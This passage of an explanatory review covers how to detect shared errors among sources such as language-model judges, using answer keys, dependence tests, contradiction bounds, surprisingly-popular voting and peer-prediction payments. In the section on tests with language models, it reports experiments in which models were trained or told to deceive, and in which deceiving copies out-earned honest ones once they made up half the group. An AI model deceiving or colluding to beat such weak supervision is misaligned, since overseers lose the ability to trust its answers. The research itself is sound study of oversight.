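The evidence from forecasting is harder to interpret. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 yes/no questions whose outcomes were already known, and reports that their errors correlated at 0.77. He contrasts this with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier work. However, he defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and because the outcome is the same for every forecaster, it raises the correlation between their errors. If half the questions resolve "yes", two forecasters who pick probabilities independently and uniformly at random will have errors that correlate at 0.75. The figure for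 the models is therefore weak evidence of shared beliefs, and the comparison with people is fair only if the human figures use the same definition.

Spiro also finds that, before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters overestimated and underestimated the same topics as the models did (a correlation of 0.87). He suggests that the models inherited these biases from human writing. If so, people would be a poor independent check on models, but the correlation rests on only five topics.

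Human judges err together partly because they rely on related evidence. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model the correlation between judges in terms of the cues they use, the weight they give each cue, and their consistency. The correlation among the cues is central in this model. Two doctors who weigh symptoms differently still tend to agree if the symptoms usually occur together.

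### Errors in the answer key

All these measurements need an answer key, and mistakes in the key can make shared error look larger or smaller than it is. If nine sources are always right but the key is wrong on 5 percent of the questions, the sources will appear to fail together on exactly those questions, with a correlation of 1. The study of numerical estimates acknowledges that errors in its key would produce the same correlations as shared knowledge. A study of models that grade writing, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), likewise cannot separate the graders' shared assumptions from unwritten conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

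Some of the apparent errors in Kohli's study may come from disputed labels. Of the 51 sentence pairs that all nine models got "wrong", 36 came from the third of the data on which people disagreed most, and on average 35 percent of people had chosen the panel's answer. But disputed labels cannot explain all the shared errors. On the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. Chen's mathematics problems have answers that anyone competent can verify, and the models failed together on those too.

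A key that repeats the sources' mistakes has the opposite effect. In the shared-belief example with a fidelity of 0.8, suppose the key records the shared belief. Each source will appear right 80 percent of the time instead of 74, and the measured correlation will be zero instead of 0.17, so the sources will look independent even though they share a false belief about a tenth of the claims. Similarly, if most of Kohli's annotators misread a sentence in the same way, the key contains their misreading, and a model that makes the same mistake is marked correct.

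Correlation studies can measure shared error only on claims whose truth someone has already established by other means, such as a proof or an observed outcome. These claims may be unrepresentative, because people can correct a mistaken belief once someone has checked it. Shared error could be more common among unchecked claims, and these studies would not detect it.

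## Can dependence between sources be detected from their reports?

The studies of language models and physicians had answer keys. Without one, an analyst can still look for sources that agree with each other more than their agreement with everyone else would predict. This can work if only some of the sources depend on each other, but if all of them share one belief, there is no outside source to compare them with.

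### A test with four sources

Three sources supply three correlations for three unknown signal strengths, which leaves nothing over to check the model with. Four sources supply six correlations for four unknowns. If the sources are conditionally independent, each correlation is a product a_i a_j, so c_12 · c_34 equals a_1 a_2 a_3 a_4. The other two ways of pairing off the sources give the same number, and therefore

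c_12 · c_34 = c_13 · c_24 = c_14 · c_23.

If a fourth source with an accuracy of 0.75 is added to the earlier three, whose accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, all three products are 0.096. If source 2 then starts copying source 1 on half of the claims, the correlation between them rises from 0.48 to 0.74, and source 2's accuracy rises to 0.85. The three products become 0.148, 0.112 and 0.112. They are no longer all equal, so the sources fail the test.

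The failure shows that some sources are dependent, but it doesn't show which. The first product is too large either because sources 1 and 2 are dependent or because sources 3 and 4 are. Both explanations fit, with different accuracies:

| Source | Accuracy if 1 and 2 are dependent | Accuracy if 3 and 4 are dependent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

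Both columns imply the same frequency for every pattern of reports, so a fifth, independent source would help tell them apart, but more claims from the same four would not. If only one pair is dependent, the test fails for every set of four sources that contains both members of that pair and passes for the other sets.

When all four sources report the same shared belief, each correlation is (2f_i − 1)(2f_j − 1), where f_i is the fidelity of source i. The three products are equal again, so the test passes however often the belief is wrong. It also passes when three sources share a belief and the fourth has its own access to the truth. Each product then contains one correlation involving the fourth source, so the factor 1 − 2ε appears once in all three.

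### Three independent groups

Copying does not prevent identification if an analyst can sort the sources into three groups that are independent of one another given the truth. The analyst then treats each group as a single source, as in Allman and colleagues' extension of Kruskal's theorem. If each group's patterns of reports have different probabilities for true and false claims, the data determine those probabilities, up to the label swap. These probabilities already include the effects of any copying within the group, however extensive.

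Suppose three news agencies are each wrong about a tenth of claims, with errors that are independent given the truth. Newspapers reproduce their agency's version with a fidelity of 0.8, so their accuracy is 0.74. Two papers that use the same agency have a correlation of 0.36, and two that use different agencies have a correlation of 0.23. If an analyst applies the three-source formula to papers from one agency, it gives an accuracy of 0.80, which is actually their fidelity to the agency. Applying it to one paper from each agency gives their real accuracy, 0.74. The corresponding signal strengths are 0.6 and 0.48, and their ratio, 0.8, equals 1 − 2ε, where ε is the agency's error rate. The analyst can therefore also calculate that ε is 0.1.

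Two agencies are not enough to determine how accurate each one is. Comparing correlations within and between them gives only the product of their signal strengths, here 0.64. Each agency could be wrong about 10 percent of claims, or one could always be right and the other wrong about 18 percent. Even with three agencies, if all of them rely on the same mistaken official statement, the calculation measures how closely they follow that statement.

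### Learning the groups from the reports

Often nobody knows which sources depend on each other. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, show how to infer the groups of dependent sources from the covariances between reports. In their model, the members of each group depend on a shared hidden variable, which they compare to an unobserved teacher. The teachers are conditionally independent given the truth, and the members of a group are conditionally independent given their teacher.

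The method rests on the four-source test. For sources i, j, k and l, let r_ij be the covariance of i's and j's reports, and consider

r_ij · r_kl − r_il · r_kj.

This difference is zero when all four sources come from different groups, but generally not when i and j share a group and the other two come from outside it. For each pair i and j, Jaffe and colleagues add up the sizes of these differences over all choices of k and l. A large total suggests that i and j belong to the same group. They then use a clustering algorithm to sort the sources into groups, repeat this for different numbers of groups, and keep the solution that best reproduces the covariances.

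Once the groups are identified, two ordinary Dawid–Skene problems remain. The first is to infer each teacher's opinions from its group's reports. The second is to infer the truth from those opinions, treating the teachers as independent sources.

Jaffe and colleagues prove that the totals separate the groups if the sources are accurate enough and the dependence is strong enough. The proof assumes equal groups and an equal number of true and false claims. Its lower bound for two sources in the same group contains the factor 1 − 3/K, where K is the number of groups, so it guarantees nothing unless there are more than three groups. Large groups are also harder to find. In simulations with 20 sources, including one dependent group, the method did about as well as a rule given the true structure until the group had six members, then did worse as the group grew towards ten.

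They also tested the method on data from a competition to find cancer mutations in DNA. Participants had the verdicts of about a hundred programs on more than 100,000 items. The table gives the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates.

| Data set | Majority vote | Independence assumed, accuracies inferred | Independence assumed, true accuracies supplied | Groups inferred | Best single program |
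|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| S2 | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| S3 | 4.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.5% |

Supplying the true accuracies made no difference, but modelling the dependence reduced the error in all three data sets. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) applies the method to the search for new particles at colliders.

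An analyst who finds only one group with this method can't tell whether the sources respond independently to the truth or all follow one fallible teacher. This is because, as Jaffe and colleagues remark, a model with a single group is the same as the Dawid–Skene model if the teacher is always right.

Deliberate collusion raises a similar problem. In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) let saboteurs coordinate however they like, as long as they do not see the honest workers' answers. The method divides the crowd in two by finding workers whose rates of agreement have the simple structure implied by the Dawid–Skene model. With K possible answers, it requires more than K² honest workers, or at least five for yes/no claims, but in principle the saboteurs can outnumber them. To decide which group is honest, the analyst must know one trustworthy worker or assume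 that most workers are honest.

### Rival models that fit equally well

Medical tests can depend on each other without forming groups. A mild infection, for example, may be harder for every test to detect. Statisticians commonly model this kind of dependence in two ways. A random-effects model gives each patient a hidden trait, such as severity, that raises or lowers the chance of a positive result on all the tests. A finite mixture model assumes that some patients are so clearly ill or healthy that every test gets them right, and that the tests err independently on everyone else.

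*A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) shows that the wrong model of dependence can bias estimates of the tests' error rates and the disease's prevalence. With few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which one is wrong. The paper supports this with simulations, real data and results for unlimited samples. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021) reports that the two kinds of dependence are typically very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer, and few studies use that many.

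In *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, Erosheva and Joutard give an example in which 4,583 women took six tests for chlamydia. All six tests were negative for 4,328 women and positive for 87. In the table, a lower misfit is better, and a test's sensitivity is the share of infected women it detects.

| Model | Misfit (Pearson) | Misfit (likelihood ratio) | Sensitivity of GenProbe test | Sensitivity of Abbott test |
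|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 605 | 180 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Random effects | 48.6 | 42 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Finite mixture | 48.7 | 76 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The independence model fits badly, so the data show that the tests are dependent. The other two models fit almost equally well on the Pearson measure, but one implies that the GenProbe test misses 22 percent of infected women and the other implies 11 percent.

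The random-effects model fits better by likelihood ratio, but a better fit does not reliably mean better estimates. Erosheva and Joutard also simulated 4,000 patients and six tests, each with a true sensitivity of 0.90. When the data came from a random-effects model, the two models had nearly the same log-likelihood (−5,063 and −5,064) but estimated the sensitivity at 0.94 and 0.88. When the data came from a more complicated model, the finite mixture fitted far better than the random-effects model, but its estimate of 0.79 was further from the true value than the random-effects estimate of 0.87.

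Fitting the independence model and looking for pairs of tests that it describes poorly can locate the dependence in the wrong pair. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tried this on simulated data from four tests, two of which were dependent in patients with the disease. They covered 504 combinations of sample size, prevalence, accuracy and strength of dependence, with 1,000 data sets for each. The most sensitive check flagged the dependent pair in 12.1 percent of data sets and the other two tests, which were independent, in 64.9 percent. With 5,000 patients, it flagged the independent pair in 80 percent.

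The check flags the wrong pair because the independence model overestimates the dependent tests' accuracy to fit their frequent agreement. In one case where every test was 90 percent accurate, the dependent tests agreed on 87 percent of patients, and the fitted model predicted 86 percent. The independent pair agreed on 82 percent, but the model predicted only 79 percent, so the independent pair seemed to be the dependent one. The four-source example has the same ambiguity. Across all the data sets, the model overestimated the dependent tests' sensitivities by a median of 9 percentage points. The check worked mainly when the independent tests were much more accurate than the dependent ones.

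Statisticians disagree about what to do next. Albert and Dodd recommend fitting several models and reporting the range of estimates, which in effect treats accuracy as partially identified. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) is more critical of the whole approach. It derives the formulas for three tests and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails. Okkaoglu and colleagues would ideally specify the dependence in advance, from knowledge of how the tests work. Albert and Dodd later proposed giving some patients a definitive test, which supplies an anchor.

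### Contradictions

Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". The rate at which two models both accept both claims is a lower bound on their shared errors, and this holds without modelling how those errors depend on each other.

Gorbett and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible without labels or further assumptions. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, and without labels it could be either. There are three cases:

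- If both models accept both claims, they share an error whichever claim is false.
- If they accept exactly one claim in common, they share an error if that claim is false and do not if it is true.
- If they accept no claim in common, they do not share an error.

If the models are right wherever they could be, their only shared errors are on pairs where both contradict themselves, so the true rate can be as low as the lower bound. The upper bound assumes that every claim they both accept is false wherever possible. Suppose two models both contradict themselves on the same 6 of 100 pairs and accept exactly one claim in common on another 84. They could then share anywhere from 6 to 90 errors.

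Reports alone cannot reveal a consistent reversal, in which a model accepts the false statement in a pair and rejects the true one. A model that accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" is consistent whether it is right about both or wrong about both. If two models reverse the same pair, they also agree with each other. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" on that pair would make both models right without changing any of their reports, so the reports cannot distinguish shared error from shared knowledge.

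Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five data sets. They could compute the lower bound on only four of these, because the answers in the fifth, TruthfulQA, do not form pairs of logical opposites. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. They obtained each model's verdicts in two ways, from the probability it gave to answering "yes" and from a probe, a simple classifier that they had trained on labelled claims to read the verdict from the model's internal activations. The table shows what share of two models' shared errors were double contradictions and what share were double reversals. In the remaining cases, one model accepted both claims and the other reversed them.

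| Type of claim | Answers: contradictions | Answers: reversals | Probes: contradictions | Probes: reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple factual statements | 78% | 1% | 77% | 1% |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 33% | 29% | 5% | 73% |
| Whether one text follows from another | 30% | 27% | 21% | 47% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 45% | 17% | 34% | 26% |

(The figures for answers use a stricter cut-off for "yes", so that the models accept as many claims as the probes do. With the ordinary cut-off, a bias towards "yes" produces many more contradictions.)

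The probes in the table were trained on both claims in each pair, which encourages consistent verdicts. When Gorbett and colleagues trained the same type of probe on only one claim from each pair, contradictions exposed 20 percent of the common errors on the questions about passages, up from 5 percent. A low rate of contradiction is therefore weak evidence that a system is accurate when its training rewards consistency.

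The guaranteed bounds were far apart in practice. Excluding the simple factual statements, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that two models' answers jointly accepted were false, depending on the data set, but the lower bound guaranteed by contradictions was only 2 to 11 percent. For the models' answers with the ordinary cut-off, the upper bound on the rate of shared error was 71 to 94 percent, while the actual rate was 2 to 33 percent.

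Gorbett and colleagues also tried to get a tighter upper limit on shared error from the Dawid–Skene model. Two sources cannot share more errors than the more accurate one makes, so the researchers used that source's estimated error rate as the limit. On film reviews, the real rate of shared error exceeded this limit for 51 of 78 pairs of models. The estimated error rates were too low because the method counts agreement on a false claim as evidence that the claim is true.

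Labelled examples helped find errors that did not show up as contradictions. A classifier trained on the models' activations ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82 percent of the time when the training examples came from the same data set. On unfamiliar data sets, it did so about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

### Alarms from counts

A related approach is to look for disagreements that no answer key could reconcile with a required standard of accuracy. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) lists the scores the judges could have for every possible number of correct answers of each type in the answer key, given how often they gave each answer. If none of these possibilities allows all the judges to meet the standard, at least one must fall short, and an alarm goes off.

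One example uses 25 pairs of chatbot answers from a benchmark called MT-Bench. One judge is GPT-4, and the other is the majority opinion of the benchmark's authors. One judge chose model A 5 times and model B 10 times, and declared 10 ties. The other chose A 4 times and B 18 times, and declared 3 ties. Suppose each judge must correctly identify at least 70 percent of A's wins, of B's wins and of the ties. The judge who chose A 4 times can meet this standard only if A really won at most 5 times and there were at most 4 ties, which means B won at least 16 times. The other judge, who chose B only 10 times, would then have identified at most 62.5 percent of B's wins. At least one judge must therefore fall short of the standard, and we can tell this without reading the chatbot answers.

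These counts do not also rule out a 50 percent standard, although Corrada-Emmanuel states that they do. Suppose A won 7 times, B won 13 times and there were 5 ties. One judge could be right about 5 of A's wins, 10 of B's wins and all 5 ties, and the other about 4 of A's wins, all 13 of B's wins and 3 ties. Both would then be right more than half the time in every category, and this is compatible with how often each pair of verdicts occurred.

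If a correct answer key exists and the calculation is done correctly, the alarm never goes off falsely. It does not require the judges to be independent, because the list of possible scores includes those of judges with correlated errors. However, it does not show which judge is at fault, and it can go off only when judges disagree. If all the judges give the same wrong answers, the alarm does not go off, because those answers are a possible key on which every judge scores 100 percent.

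## Does it help to ask people what others will say?

The methods so far use only what sources assert about the claims themselves. We can also ask each source what it expects the others to assert, and the answers sometimes show that the majority is wrong.

### Two worlds with the same votes

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because Philadelphia is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Most also said yes when asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and they were right. People on both sides of both questions were about equally confident, so weighting the votes by confidence did not correct the error about Philadelphia.

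They prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can reliably tell such questions apart, even with ideal respondents. In their model, each person has one private piece of evidence, like the toss of a biased coin, and votes accordingly. Everyone knows how probable each answer was beforehand, and how often the coin comes up "yes" when the true answer is yes and when it is no.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
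|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" before any private evidence | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share who vote yes if the true answer is yes | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share who vote yes if the true answer is no | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| True answer | No | Yes |
| Actual share of yes votes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of yes voters | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of no voters | 5/6 | 5/6 |

The confidences follow from Bayes' rule. For a yes voter on Philadelphia, the probability that the answer is yes is

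(7/12 × 20/21) / (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3.

The last three rows are the same for both cities, so an analyst who sees only votes and confidences cannot answer both questions correctly.

The general proof constructs such a pair of worlds for any set of beliefs. Suppose a share f(s) of respondents have evidence s and, because of it, give "yes" a probability of c(s). In one world, the overall probability of receiving evidence s, before the answer is known, is proportional to f(s)/c(s). By Bayes' rule, the probability of s when the answer is yes is then proportional to c(s) · f(s)/c(s) = f(s), which matches what the analyst observed. Dividing by 1 − c(s) instead gives a world in which the answer is no and the analyst observes the same shares. The construction works for any number of respondents, unless some of them rule out one of the answers.

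### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues therefore also ask respondents to predict how others will vote. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than predicted.

Let s be the share of people who vote for the correct answer, and s′ the share who would vote for it if it were wrong. A respondent who gives the correct answer a probability of c predicts that its share will be

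c · s + (1 − c) · s′.

People base their votes on evidence, so an answer gets a larger share of the vote when it is true (s) than when it is false (s′). Each prediction is therefore below s, unless the respondent is certain of the correct answer. On average, then, people underestimate the vote for the correct answer.

For the Philadelphia question, a "yes" voter predicts 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7 "yes" votes, and a "no" voter predicts 5/7. The average prediction is 81 percent, but only 67 percent vote "yes", so the surprisingly popular answer is "no". For the Columbia question, "yes" voters predict 1/2 and "no" voters predict 1/4, for an average of 42 percent. The actual share is again 67 percent, so the surprisingly popular answer is "yes".

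The proof assumes an unlimited number of respondents who reason correctly, know how people would vote in either world, and have evidence that is independent given the truth. The rule still works if people predict the votes only for the world they think more likely. If some people find the prediction too hard and say 50 percent, the result moves towards the majority's answer.

### Experiments with people

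Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes/no decisions.

| Question | Respondents | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Is this state's largest city its capital? | Groups of 51, 32 and 33 at MIT and Princeton | 50 per group |
| Is this trivia statement true? | 39 workers on Mechanical Turk | 80 |
| Is this skin lesion malignant? | 25 dermatologists | 80 |
| Is this artwork worth more than $30,000? | 20 MIT graduate students and 20 art professionals | 90 per group |

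Overall, the rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. Where respondents also stated their confidence, it made 35.8 percent fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2 percent fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. The improvement was largest for state capitals (48 percent) and smaller for trivia (14 percent), where most predictions were close to an even split.

The art results show that the surprisingly popular rule corrects a bias caused by counting shared background knowledge repeatedly. Most artworks are cheap, so someone who sees an unfamiliar one will reasonably guess that it is cheap, and a vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. The average professional recognised a $100,000 work as expensive 30 percent of the time, but the majority of professionals did so only 10 percent of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a verdict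 of "expensive" from 50 to about 25 percent.

Several of these question sets gave the rule unusually many chances to help. The researchers chose trivia statements so that the majority in pilot tests had been wrong about nearly half of them, and the questions about capitals always named the largest city, which is a tempting wrong answer.

Later results were weaker. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (2020), Rutchick, Ross and colleagues asked people to forecast American football games, the 2018 US elections and basketball games. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, including how they would identify experts in the first two studies.

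| Events | Forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All (students) | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| | Top fifth on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 election races | All (Mechanical Turk workers) | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| | Perfect scores on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| | Self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 465 basketball games | All (mostly knowledgeable fans) | 65.9% | 67.3% |

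Among people who had shown they knew the subject, the rule did slightly better than a majority vote, but never by more than seven events. Rutchick and colleagues had set out to replicate an earlier study of football forecasts by Lee and colleagues, which found the rule less accurate than a majority vote. But small studies can easily miss a real advantage. When Prelec and colleagues simulated studies in which 30 ideal respondents answered 50 questions, the rule's advantage was statistically significant in only 39 percent of them. Forecasting is also a harder test than geography, because nobody yet knows the answer.

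### When too few people know the truth

Rutchick and colleagues illustrate the rule with the question of whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. It is west, but most people think it is east. Suppose 30 percent know the truth and expect only 15 percent of people to answer "west". The other 70 percent expect 10 percent to answer "west". The average prediction for "west" is then 11.5 percent. Because "west" actually gets 30 percent, more than predicted, the rule chooses it.

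Now suppose that only 8 percent know the truth, and expectations stay the same. "West" gets 8 percent of the votes, but the average prediction for it is 10.4 percent, so the rule chooses "east". If nobody knows the truth, "west" gets no votes and the average prediction is 10 percent, so the rule again returns the shared error. An informed minority can therefore overturn the majority only if it is larger than people expect.

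Better reasoning by respondents would not solve this problem. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Everyone learned the state capitals from the same atlas, which wrongly lists Philadelphia, and each person remembers its answer correctly with probability 0.8. If people had no prior reason to expect either answer, a yes voter is 80 percent sure that the atlas lists Philadelphia, and so predicts 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent yes votes. A no voter predicts 32 percent. The average prediction is 61 percent and the actual vote is 80 percent, so the surprisingly popular answer is yes, which is wrong.

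The votes and predictions would be the same if the atlas were right. If people knew that a tenth of its entries were wrong, they would be less confident about the capital but would still predict the same votes, because the votes depend only on what the atlas says. The rule therefore recovers the shared belief Z, just as agreement does in the shared-belief model. The proof does not cover this case because the respondents' evidence is not independent given the truth. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that misleading evidence can defeat the rule, and suggest asking people which answer is more likely "given current evidence".

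### Predicting the average belief

The simplest form of the surprisingly popular rule handles only two possible answers. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2021) gives a method for any finite number of answers. Everyone gives a probability for each answer, and some people also predict the average of these probabilities.

The Philadelphia example shows how it works. Let m_yes be the average probability that people would give to "yes" if it were true, and m_no the average if it were false. The analyst knows neither. A yes voter, who thinks "yes" has a probability of 2/3, predicts an average of 0.595. A no voter, who gives it 1/6, predicts 0.524. This gives two equations:

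(2/3) · m_yes + (1/3) · m_no = 0.595

(1/6) · m_yes + (5/6) · m_no = 0.524

The solution is m_yes = 0.643 and m_no = 0.5. The average that people report is 0.5, which equals m_no, so the true answer is no. With L possible answers, the analyst needs L people whose beliefs are sufficiently different.

The method can still work when people misjudge the average. Their errors may average out to one bias in the yes world and another in the no world. With a large enough crowd, the method works whenever the sizes of these two biases add up to less than the gap between m_yes and m_no, which is about 14 percentage points here.

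The method also needs most people's evidence to be nearly independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues say this would be a poor assumption about political beliefs if everyone relied on the same few news sources. If everyone relied on the same atlas, the equations would give the average belief for each possible atlas entry, and the analyst would learn only which entry the atlas contained.

They tested the method on 199 participants at the National University of Singapore, who judged which of four price ranges each of 20 digital collectibles (NFTs) belonged to. Its answers were off by 1.25 ranges on average, compared with 1.50 for the range that participants thought most likely. When they merged the ranges into "low" and "high", the method was right about 12 items and the surprisingly popular rule about 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The new method was wrong about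 all four of the most expensive items.

Predictions of others' answers may not help when there are very few sources. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (Pan, Chen and Kong, 2023) studies two experts who each recommend one of two options and predict the other's recommendation. If the analyst assumes nothing about how the experts' evidence is related, no method has a better worst-case guarantee than always following the first expert. Predictions help only under further restrictions, for example if the experts are equally well informed and their evidence meets certain conditions.

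### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their answers predict other people's, has a similar problem. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a version that pays A log Pr(B's answer | A's answer) − log Pr(B's answer). Suppose A and B each say yes half the time and agree on 80 percent of questions. A earns log(0.8/0.5) when they agree and loses log(0.5/0.2) when they disagree. If both reverse all their answers, they still agree on the same questions, so A earns as much as before, provided that whoever calculates the probabilities expects reversed answers. This is the label swap again, except that people now choose whether to make it. Qiu and colleagues prove that, when people have the same prior beliefs, nobody gains by being the only one to lie and no other stable pattern of behaviour pays more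 than honesty. But another pattern may pay the same, and the proof does not cover people who coordinate their lies.

### Tests on language models

Qiu and colleagues used these payments to train a language model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it to give deceptive answers, then to prefer answers that earned high payments. This restored most of its lost accuracy, although the model that calculated the payments had only 135 million parameters. In another test, they used four copies of a model and told some of them to deceive. Honest copies earned more when there was one deceiver, but deceivers earned more when they made up at least half the group. With a smaller model calculating the payments, honest copies earned more even when the group was evenly split.

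The correlation between models' payments and their accuracy varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where payments tended to be higher when accuracy was lower.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Consensus is Not Verification* that polling models repeatedly did not consistently improve accuracy on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer. Polling often amplified misconceptions that the models shared.

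In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (2026), four language models judged 871 code-review items. The surprisingly popular rule and several related rules were each about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, although the related rules gave better-calibrated probabilities. A smaller test on general questions showed the same pattern.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation and an alternative in *Beyond Majority Voting*. They calculate predictions from how often, across many questions, one model gives a particular answer when another gives a particular answer, rather than asking the models to predict. They also shuffle the answer options, so that every label is equally likely beforehand. The calculated predictions therefore contain no presumption like the one in favour of Philadelphia for the original rule to correct, and the rule instead penalises reliable models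 for agreeing with each other as expected.

Suppose two models are always right on yes/no questions and two others guess. On one question both guessers are wrong, so the vote is tied at two each. Given the four answers, the expected number of votes for the correct answer is 2.33, because each reliable model's answer predicts the other's. The correct answer has only 2 votes, so the original rule rejects it. Ai and colleagues' "inverse surprising popularity" rule calculates the expected number as if each model had given the opposite answer. That number is 1.67, which is below 2, so the rule chooses the correct answer.

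They prove that the correct answer's average lead is never smaller under a majority vote than under the original rule, and never smaller under the inverse rule than under a majority vote. The proof assumes that errors are conditionally independent and that no model does worse than guessing. They also use the agreement data to estimate each model's accuracy and weight its vote. Rozza and colleagues list this method among the published ones closest to their own. The table gives results for four models.

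| Task | Majority vote | Inverse rule | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two answers people prefer | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU (four-option exam questions) | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Which women will leave a maternal-health phone programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |
| MMLU questions where at least two models chose the same wrong answer | 17.2% | 18.7% | 24.8% | – |

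The gains over a majority vote are consistent but small. Unlike the human respondents' predictions, the predictions in these rules only summarize the models' own answers, so they cannot add evidence about the truth. The bottom row covers only questions on which a majority vote is bound to do badly. The weighted vote corrected some of those errors but was still wrong on three-quarters of the questions.

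## How much independent or checked evidence is enough?

Predictions and payments don't correct a shared mistake, so an analyst needs an anchor to learn how often the shared belief is wrong. The anchor can be an independent source, which covers many claims but has its own errors, or a set of claims that someone has checked. How much of either she needs depends on what she wants to find out.

### Independent channels

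A channel is a separate route from the truth to the reports. Twenty encyclopaedias that follow one chronicle share a single channel, because the truth reaches all of them through the same belief. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* showed that using models from several developers does not guarantee several channels.

Suppose half of all claims are true and the shared belief Z is wrong about a tenth of them (ε = 0.1), so its signal strength is 1 − 2ε = 0.8. A second source, Y, has an accuracy of 0.85, so its signal strength is 0.7. If Y's errors are independent of Z's given the truth, the correlation between Z and Y is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

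The analyst cannot observe Z directly, but she can calculate this correlation. The three-source formula gives source 1, from the earlier example, a fidelity to Z of 0.9, which corresponds to a strength of 0.8. Source 1's reports correlate with Y's at 0.448, so the correlation between Z and Y's reports is 0.448/0.8 = 0.56.

If Y and Z both beat chance, this number only places ε between 0 and 0.22. If Y is perfect, Z has a strength of 0.56 and ε is 0.22. If Z is perfect, Y has an accuracy of 0.78 and ε is 0. Every combination in between fits equally well.

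If the analyst knows Y's accuracy, perhaps because someone has tested Y on other claims, she can divide 0.56 by 0.7 to get 0.8, so ε is 0.1. Her estimate of ε is sensitive to errors in Y's accuracy. If she believes Y's accuracy is 0.85 when it is really 0.80, the correlation will be 0.48 and she will put ε at 0.16 instead of 0.1.

A second independent source, W, removes the need to know Y's accuracy. If W's accuracy is 0.75, it correlates with Z at 0.40 and with Y at 0.35. Applying the three-source formula to the three channels gives

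(1 − 2ε)² = 0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35 = 0.64,

so ε is again 0.1.

| Evidence besides the shared belief | What the analyst can infer about ε |
|---|---|
| None | Between 0 and 0.5 |
| Y, accuracy unknown | Between 0 and 0.22 |
| Y, accuracy known to be 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Y and W, accuracies unknown | 0.10 |

(All four rows assume that each channel beats chance.)

Independent channels also help with individual claims. Before Y and W report, the odds that Z is right about a claim are 9 to 1. If Y agrees with Z, the odds rise to 51 to 1. If Y disagrees but W agrees, they fall to about 4.8 to 1, so Z is still more likely right than wrong. If both disagree, the odds are 9 / (17/3 × 3), or about 1 to 2, and the analyst should reject the shared belief. Both disagree on about 10 percent of claims, and rejecting the shared belief in those cases raises her overall accuracy from 90 to 93 percent.

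### Checked claims

Very few checks are needed to settle the label swap. If Z is wrong about a tenth of claims, we can still use it to check a claim on which the three sources agree. When Z agrees with them, the result favours the correct reading by about 8 to 1, compared with 84 to 1 earlier. Three such results in a row favour it by more than 500 to 1.

Measuring ε takes many more. Assume there are enough sources for their majority to reveal Z. If the analyst checks n claims chosen at random, the 95 percent margin of error on her estimate of ε is about

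1.96 × √(ε(1 − ε)/n).

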